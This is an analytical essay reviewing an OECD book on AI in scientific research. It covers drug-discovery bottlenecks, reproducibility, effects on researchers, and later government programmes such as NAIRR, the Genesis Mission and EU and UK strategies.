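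By late 2026, AI had done things that are very hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a lookup table. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input, and no training set could have contained the answer because nobody had known it. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI released its own refutation the same month, with a machine-checked proof.

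The result also weakens a point King and Zenil made about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. They questioned how much of its success was due to AI, because people had chosen its main processing steps and how to represent the problem. That doubt was reasonable for AlphaFold 2, but it does not apply to an algorithm whose core a model found without human help.

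In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen wrote that computers still could not "formulate interesting research questions, design proper experiments", or understand and describe their limitations. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn tested the choice of experiments separately from the work of running them. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Gundersen's claim about designing experiments therefore no longer holds for AI research of this kind, but it may still hold in biology or chemistry, where an experiment involves more than running a program and a bad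 choice can waste weeks.

Gundersen's doubts about interesting questions have held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This suggests that benchmarks miss much of what Epoch looks for in its own work.

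The sceptics therefore underestimated how far systems based on deep learning could go, but this does not quite prove that more data was the solution. Developers now also train language models on problems with checkable solutions and let them write and run programs. The ability to run programs gives a model something very like the symbolic engine that King and Zenil said it would need.

### Is chemistry what holds drug research back?

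Even an AI that reasons well may not speed up a field much if the delay comes from something other than reasoning. King, Peter and Courtney thought the delay in drug research came largely from making and testing molecules. A company first screens a large collection of compounds for signs of activity. Chemists then typically spend several years improving the promising ones, and each round requires designing new compounds, making them by hand and running biological tests. The laboratories are empty most of the time, because people work in them for only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

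King, Peter and Courtney wanted automated systems to run this whole cycle of design, synthesis and testing. Their eventual goal was to cut the time needed to optimise good candidates from weeks to hours, and to produce compounds ready for preclinical development in months rather than years. (The "weeks" presumably refer to a single round, since they put the whole process at several years.) They expected little from better design software alone, because a slow laboratory cannot make molecules as fast as a computer can design them.

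Jack Scannell of the University of Edinburgh makes the case against looking to chemistry in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, compound screening, computer-aided design and other tools became far more efficient. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues called this decline Eroom's Law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards).

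The number of drugs approved each year stayed at around 20 to 30 until about 2010 and has since roughly doubled, but spending per drug rose enormously. Approvals are a crude measure, since a vaccine that ends a pandemic counts the same as a drug slightly better than its predecessor. Scannell therefore checks the result against financial returns on drug research, which have fallen since about 2000.

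Part of Scannell's explanation is that a new drug has to compete with good old drugs for the same disease, which become much cheaper when their patents expire but work as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record. This supports the view that ideas have not necessarily become scarcer, because a good idea for a new antidepressant may no longer be worth developing.

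The other part concerns disease models, the cells, animals or computer programs in which researchers test a drug before giving it to people. A model's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of candidate drugs matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidates, of which 100 would work in patients, and a model that passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The model will pass 80 good candidates and 990 bad ones, so 7.5% of those that pass will work. If the company can afford 20 human trials, it should expect one or two successes. Screening a million similar candidates with the same model and pass mark would leave that share at 7.5%. But if a better model still passes 80% of the good candidates and only 2% of the bad ones, the share rises to 29%, and 20 trials should produce almost six successes.

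A company can also use a larger collection to be choosier, so quantity does have some value. Scannell's calculations suggest that it has less than people assume. In Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview given since the book came out, Scannell broadly agrees that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 can make up for screening a hundred times fewer compounds. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.)

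Scannell argues that companies invest too little in better models, despite their value, because they cannot keep the benefit to themselves. A company can patent a molecule, but once early trials have shown publicly that a biological mechanism matters in patients, competitors can design their own drugs against that mechanism without having paid for the model that revealed it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Scannell adds in the interview that staff risk having their projects cancelled if they admit their models are poor, and that academics gain more from an exciting false positive than from carefully checking whether a mouse resembles a patient.

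Scannell therefore predicted that AI would be helpful but not revolutionary. AI was making most progress in chemistry, which was rarely the constraint, and it had poor data to learn from in the diseases that most needed new drugs. The history of earlier tools is some evidence for this but doesn't prove it, because AI might improve the disease models as well as the molecules. In *AI in drug discovery*, Szalay was more hopeful that AI could reduce the risk in early research as well as its cost. Szalay works for Turbine.AI, a Hungarian company in the field.

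Scannell has since softened this position somewhat. Lubroth reports that Scannell praises several companies, some of which Scannell advises, that start from human data and use AI to get more out of it. But Scannell also says that feeding AI with data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Approvals per dollar stopped declining around 2010, well before today's AI, and have been roughly flat since. About 90% of projects still fail in people after promising results in animals and cells.

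Clinical results for AI-designed drugs are encouraging but too few to change that picture. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). The company Insilico Medicine had used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule, so the trial tested both uses. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. But the trial had only 71 patients divided among four groups, and it was mainly meant to check safety. Many drugs have looked good at this stage and failed in larger trials. To overturn Scannell's argument, AI-designed drugs would have to succeed in late trials more often than other drugs do.

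### Does automation make science more reliable?

King, Peter and Courtney expected robots to make science more rigorous as well as faster. A robot can record every step of an experiment in a standard format at no extra cost, which helps other laboratories to repeat the work and makes fraud harder. It also records failed experiments, which scientists have little incentive to do. They even credited robot scientists with "unbiased, near-optimal probabilistic reasoning". King was more cautious in his essay with Zenil, where they noted that AI trained on examples labelled by people inherits their mistakes, although it could also help to detect them.

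Gundersen gives reasons to doubt that good records are enough. He considers a result reproducible if independent researchers reach the same conclusion using the original team's documentation, but he distinguishes degrees of success. Suppose a program sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If another team runs the same code on the same pictures and gets identical labels, it has shown little more than that the result does not depend on the computer. If the team writes its own code, collects new pictures and still finds that the method works, the conclusion deserves much more trust. Robots are excellent at repeating a procedure exactly, but they also repeat any flaw in its design.

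Even AI research, whose experiments run entirely on computers and should be easy to document, may be largely irreproducible. Gundersen cites an estimate by John Ioannidis that 70% of it cannot be reproduced. In earlier work, Gundersen and a colleague found that only 6% of papers at leading AI conferences explicitly stated their research question and 5% their hypothesis. Researchers can also run a program many times with different random settings and report only the best result. The 70% figure is a suggestion, not a count of failed replications, and it applies to research on AI, so it does not show that robots produce unreliable results in biology.

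*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) gives firmer numbers, from attempts to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers. The replication team had to abandon eight because it could not obtain the data or hardware. Half of the other 22 proved at least partly reproducible. The success rate was 86% when the original researchers had shared both code and data, and 33% when they had shared only data. Poorly documented data made papers harder to reproduce, but poor documentation of shared code made little difference. These results partly support King, Peter and Courtney, because automated laboratories are good at producing complete records.

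In medical imaging, a result can be repeatable and still useless. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 62 published studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images. None had potential for clinical use. Some of the field's problems come from the data. If software labels X-rays by searching the accompanying reports for the word "pneumonia", it may mark a patient with "no history of pneumonia" as having the disease. A bigger dataset labelled this way will contain more of these errors.

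Varoquaux and Cheplygina also looked at more than 500 publications on predicting Alzheimer's disease and found that studies with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy. Larger samples are closer to real conditions and give a better estimate of performance, so the high accuracy reported in small studies was probably overstated. In most of the eight imaging competitions they analysed, the gap between the leading programs was no bigger than the variation they would expect from using a different set of test images, so the winner may just have been lucky. Faster automation would not fix these problems and could produce more papers with the same faults.

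There is some evidence that AI is increasing output while making quality harder to judge. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed papers posted to three large online repositories. Researchers who appeared to have started using language models then posted at least a third more papers. Sophisticated writing had previously been a sign of a better paper, but in papers written with AI it no longer was, so reviewers who are short of time have lost a useful way to judge quality. They also cannot simply hand the checking to AI, because Epoch AI found that models favoured their own output over better work by people.

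Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri were more concerned about the scientists. Automation removes some routine tasks, such as moving liquids between tubes, but Ribeiro and colleagues found in their research on synthetic biology that it creates others. Someone has to prepare and supervise the robots, and more experiments produce more data to check and standardise. Junior researchers tend to do this work, which counts for little when they apply for jobs because hiring depends on publications. They may also get the blame if a machine breaks down and delays an experiment.

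Junior researchers also learn by doing the work that machines are taking over. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri compare them to airline pilots, who need to practise flying by hand in case the autopilot fails. Statistical software created a similar problem by letting researchers run tests they did not fully understand, and some scholars think the resulting misuse contributed to the reproducibility crisis. It is hard to say how much training scientists have lost to AI so far, but its use has spread. More than half of the 5,000 researchers in a 2025 survey already used it (cited in Guellec and Vincent-Lancrin, 2026, *Generative AI and the Transformation of Scientific Research*). If the critics are right about training, the damage may take years to appear, because today's senior scientists learned without these tools and can still recognise many of the mistakes.

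## What did the book advise governments to do, and what has been done?

Most of the book's advice is for governments, though some is for universities, journals and research funders. Nolan's overview gathers the contributors' suggestions into 17 boxes, which the OECD condenses in its executive summary. Most of the suggestions are about getting more AI into research, but Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri wanted governments to study what automation does to scientists' work and training.

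### Computing, data and robots

Many university scientists could not afford the computers that modern AI needs. Szalay estimated that the AI used in early drug discovery costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Technology companies offer academics some free computing time, but Georgia Tourassi, Mallikarjun Shankar and Feiyi Wang of the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States warned that it is not guaranteed. Successful applicants to the centre get about 100 times the computing time that a university can usually offer, but researchers ask for up to five times more than the centre has.

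Tourassi, Shankar and Wang wanted national laboratories to help universities and partner countries, and to offer training that takes students from using a personal computer to using a national machine. They also proposed that leading countries pool some of their computing power, perhaps across the whole OECD. Szalay added that researchers need data engineers as well as machines, because moving data and code through a large system takes skill. He suggested grants that would require universities to combine their AI resources.

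Medical data are scattered among hospitals, and privacy rules limit sharing. Mathieu Galtier and Darius Meadon recommended federated learning, in which hospitals train a model on their own records, in turn or in parallel, and share only what it has learned. They wanted governments to pay for the shared systems because hospitals and research centres would otherwise be slow to co-operate. In return, recipients would have to follow common rules on security and data formats.

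The OECD called bringing roboticists and scientists together "one priority" for laboratory robotics. King, Peter and Courtney, who had complained about ill-suited industrial arms, argued that governments were best placed to set up joint programmes. Many laboratory instruments also produce data in the manufacturer's own format, without a proper record of the experiment, so machines from different makers are hard to connect. Governments could bring manufacturers and laboratories together to agree on standard interfaces. They could also back ambitious projects such as the Nobel Turing Challenge, which might attract young scientists and speed up agreement on standards.

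### Was AI research too narrow?

Other recommendations were about what kind of AI to develop. In the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, Joel Klinger and Juan Mateos-Garcia asked whether researchers were putting too much effort into deep learning. Their evidence came from *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), an earlier study they wrote with Stathoulopoulos. The three identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million from the online repository arXiv and used the abstracts to measure how varied the topics were.

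The variety of topics in AI research grew from the late 2000s, levelled off in the mid-2010s and then began to fall. Work became concentrated on a few topics related to deep learning, even though the field was expanding rapidly and 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018.

In 2020, one AI paper in five had at least one author from a private company. Companies' research was narrower than universities', even after adjusting for the number of papers. Other researchers cited it more than work on the same topics without company authors. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also covered fewer topics than their size would suggest. These universities tend to be the companies' main collaborators.

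Klinger and Mateos-Garcia admit they cannot show that companies caused the narrowing or that it did harm. Researchers may just have abandoned dead ends. The case for variety rests mainly on economic reasoning. New technologies often combine older ideas, as when the Go program AlphaGo joined deep learning to traditional search methods. Some fields lack the data that deep learning needs. And if the leading method turns out to have a serious flaw, society will want an alternative ready to use.

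The market may not preserve these alternatives. Once a method is ahead, companies build hardware and software for it and students learn it, which puts it further ahead. Deep learning, for example, benefited from graphics chips designed for computer games. Klinger and Mateos-Garcia therefore wanted public funders to support other methods and tolerate failures. They also proposed more money for university research and new tests to expose deep learning's weaknesses.

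Two other contributors had more specific projects in mind:

- Ken Forbus wanted governments to fund open knowledge bases. Companies had already built stores of billions of facts for web search and advertising, but Forbus thought they would not pay for one that tied scientific concepts to everyday knowledge. A biology knowledge base, for example, would need ordinary facts about animals and plants as well as biochemistry. Scientists and volunteers could help to build it, as they do with Wikipedia.
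- Joaquin Vanschoren wanted support for AutoML, because AI experts were too scarce to staff thousands of laboratories. Most AutoML researchers tested their methods on technical benchmarks, so governments could fund competitions on real scientific problems. They could also support public platforms that record which models work best on which data.

Progress in language models has weakened this part of the advice. In 2020, Klinger and colleagues argued for pursuing several approaches until researchers knew more about their merits and dangers. Researchers now know much more about the merits. Systems built on deep learning have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, and a large public programme for rival methods would probably have achieved less. Language models also learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, which was much of what Forbus wanted to supply by hand.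 AI agents that write code and choose experiments can do some of the work intended for AutoML.

The best reply is that funding a variety of methods is a form of insurance, which can be worth buying even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Companies already spend so much on deep learning that a little more public money makes hardly any difference, but the same sum could keep a neglected field going. Older methods have also proved useful in combination with new ones. For example, the programs that check AI-written proofs follow explicit logical rules, much like the symbolic AI that King and Zenil wanted to revive. This is a good argument for a modest, steady budget for methods that can complement deep learning, but not for trying to replace it. The case for a huge hand-built store of common sense now looks weak.

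### Quality, jobs and misuse

Researchers build careers by publishing new methods, which leaves little time for testing old ones. Varoquaux and Cheplygina wanted funders to pay for replications and for rigorous evaluation of existing algorithms, and to open these grants to young researchers without permanent jobs. Gundersen wanted AI research to be as reproducible as physics. He thought funders should require scientists to share code and data freely, journals should adopt the checklists that reviewers use at AI conferences, and universities should consider openness when hiring.

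Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri proposed that funders assess a technology's effects on research work both before it is introduced and while scientists are using it. They said the people promoting the technology should never do this alone, and that funders should decide in advance how to respond to the findings. They also noted that project grants are badly suited to paying for mid-priced equipment that many projects share, which could be a serious obstacle for laboratory robots.

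The OECD's advice on language models was much less detailed. It repeated Byun and Stuhlmüller's warning about poor papers and noted that the models could also put speakers of some languages at a disadvantage. It called for attention and monitoring, but otherwise mainly passed on a proposal by van Dis and colleagues for an international forum to consider questions such as which steps of AI-assisted research a person must check. The lack of detail is understandable because ChatGPT was so new, but the rise in papers written with AI has since made this one of the more urgent problems in the book.

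Nolan added a danger that Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri had not raised. In 2022, researchers at a drug company reported that AI developed to avoid toxic molecules could also be used to design them, though they did not make any. The overview lists several ways to reduce the risk:

- Drug companies could agree on a code of conduct covering staff training and access to sensitive technology.
- A hotline could let people report attempts to develop toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.
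- Conferences, review boards and funders could ask for a statement of a project's possible effects.
- Universities could teach more ethics, especially to computer scientists.
- Developers could offer a model through a controlled online interface and provide its code and data only on request.

The last idea conflicts with Gundersen's rule that scientists should share code and data freely. A sensible compromise would exempt the few models that could help someone make a weapon, but the OECD does not say who would identify those models.

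### Poorer countries

Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.03% of AI conference papers in 2020, compared with 27% for East Asia and the Pacific. John Shawe-Taylor and Davor Orlič described how AI4D Africa, a research network founded in 2019 with Canadian support, helped by funding projects with budgets of $5,000 to $8,000 each. One call for these micro-projects helped to create a continent-wide competition on leishmaniasis, a neglected disease. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič thought the projects could achieve more as parts of a co-ordinated programme, and that the region should get far more money overall.

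Gregg Barrett's essay shows why small grants are not enough. African researchers lack both powerful computers and the engineers who prepare data and set up the software. The Cirrus project, based at Wits University in Johannesburg, was designed to provide both free to academic institutions. An $8,000 grant can pay for a study of a local language, but not for the training runs Szalay described. Peter Addo suggested that aid agencies could also support research centres and help countries write data-protection laws.

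The OECD's executive summary says that low-cost models of support "have been proven". That is too strong, because the overview gives examples of projects but no measurements of their results. AI research is also very unevenly distributed across the world. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the company Digital Science, finds that the United States, China and Western Europe dominate AI publications and grants, while most developing regions contribute less than 5%.

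### Many proposals, few priorities

The OECD does not rank the recommendations in the book's 17 boxes, estimate their total cost or set deadlines. Where it mentions cost, it is vague, saying for example that knowledge bases would need "relatively small amounts" of public money.

This follows from how Nolan assembled the advice. Each group of contributors knew its own field and often recommended spending more on it. For example, King and Zenil take part in the Nobel Turing Challenge, and Tourassi, Shankar and Wang work at the kind of laboratory they wanted governments to use. The contributors may well be right, but nobody compared their proposals with the alternatives.

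Computing power and data engineers have the strongest case for priority, because many of the other projects depend on them and demand at Oak Ridge already far exceeded supply. Standard interfaces for instruments are also attractive, because they should cost little and rival manufacturers are unlikely to agree on them without outside pressure.

### American programmes

The United States has since built much of the shared infrastructure the contributors wanted, though it had planned some of it before the book came out. Hey and Szalay both pointed to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), then a proposal to give researchers access to computing, data and AI models. A pilot began in January 2024 and, according to GovExec (2026), was due to expire in January 2026. It has supported over 800 projects, with help from more than 25 private partners, and the National Science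 Foundation (NSF) is now turning it into a lasting service.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a single online portal and provide training and technical help, which should meet part of Szalay's demand for engineers. But the $7 million a year pays for co-ordination, so any large new supply of computing power has to come from NAIRR's partners. NAIRR's legal position is also unsettled. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

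The Genesis Mission is much bigger. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It combines government data, supercomputers and AI models, and one of its goals is to build automated laboratories that scientists can use from anywhere in the country. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says more than 15 agencies will contribute, but does not break down the total of more than $5 billion.

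AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives some of the components. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) adds a later round:

| Source or use of the money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, first 278 projects | Over $250 million | The department chose the projects in July 2026 |
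| Department of Energy, 12 larger projects | $159 million | The department announced them in October 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027 | The department said in July that it was "on track" to commit this |
| NASA | Over $100 million over several years | NASA's head gave this as an estimate |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | Partners have promised it, and some may come as free services |

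The federal amounts that AIP lists total about $1.85 billion, and the Defense Department accounts for roughly four-fifths of that. Some of the mission's work, such as designing parts for nuclear weapons faster, is also far from what the OECD had in mind.

It is hard to tell how much of the money is new. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the American think tank IFP, found that most of the early funding came from the Department of Energy's regular budget. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, this money would have come from the department's Office of Science, its main funder of basic research. The House spending bill instead gave the new office no money and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $275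 million more than in 2026. These figures imply that the administration's request would have cut the Office of Science by about $1.1 billion.

*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) also reports large cuts at agencies that lead the government's work on AI. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

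The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, whereas the OECD set no deadline. But the White House also describes the aim as doubling the country's R&D *output*. If output doubled while spending rose by half, productivity would rise by only a third. Neither aim comes with a definition of what to count. IFP complained that the Department of Energy had 26 separate challenges, while the Manhattan Project, to which the government compared the mission, had one goal. IFP wanted fewer challenges with measurable results. In July, the White House listed 18 challenges for the whole government.

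The programme matches some of the book's advice on people. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a scheme to train scientists in both AI and another field. But the White House announcement doesn't include assessments of research jobs like those Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri wanted. AIP reports that agencies were separately instructed to study which research programmes have the greatest impact, which is useful but doesn't cover researchers' working lives.

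### Europe, Britain and the OECD since 2023

The European Union's plans are closer to the OECD's list. The European Strategy for AI in Science, which the European Commission launched in October 2025, included €600 million to improve researchers' access to computing power. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Purificato, Bili and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence behind the strategy and recommends open data and models, investment in supercomputers, and training for people who know both AI and a scientific field.

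Purificato and colleagues also warn that AI could narrow the questions that scientists ask in every field, a risk that the 2023 overview barely considered. Klinger and Mateos-Garcia had worried about a narrower range of AI methods. A model trained on existing papers may steer its users towards subjects that are already well documented. Buying more computers would not solve this, and could make it worse if everyone used them to run the same few models.

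The British government published its AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding. Like the American programme, it focuses on using AI in research.

The OECD has since returned to some questions its book left open. Guellec and Vincent-Lancrin, writing for the organisation's 2026 review of digital education, examine how generative AI affects creativity, reliability and publishing in research. They report that the share of scientific publications engaging with AI rose from about 2% in 2015 to 8% in 2022, before most scientists had used a chatbot. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four scenarios. Governments could test the 2023 recommendations against such scenarios. Shared data would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but a ten-year AutoML programme makes sense only if AI agents do not achieve its goals sooner.
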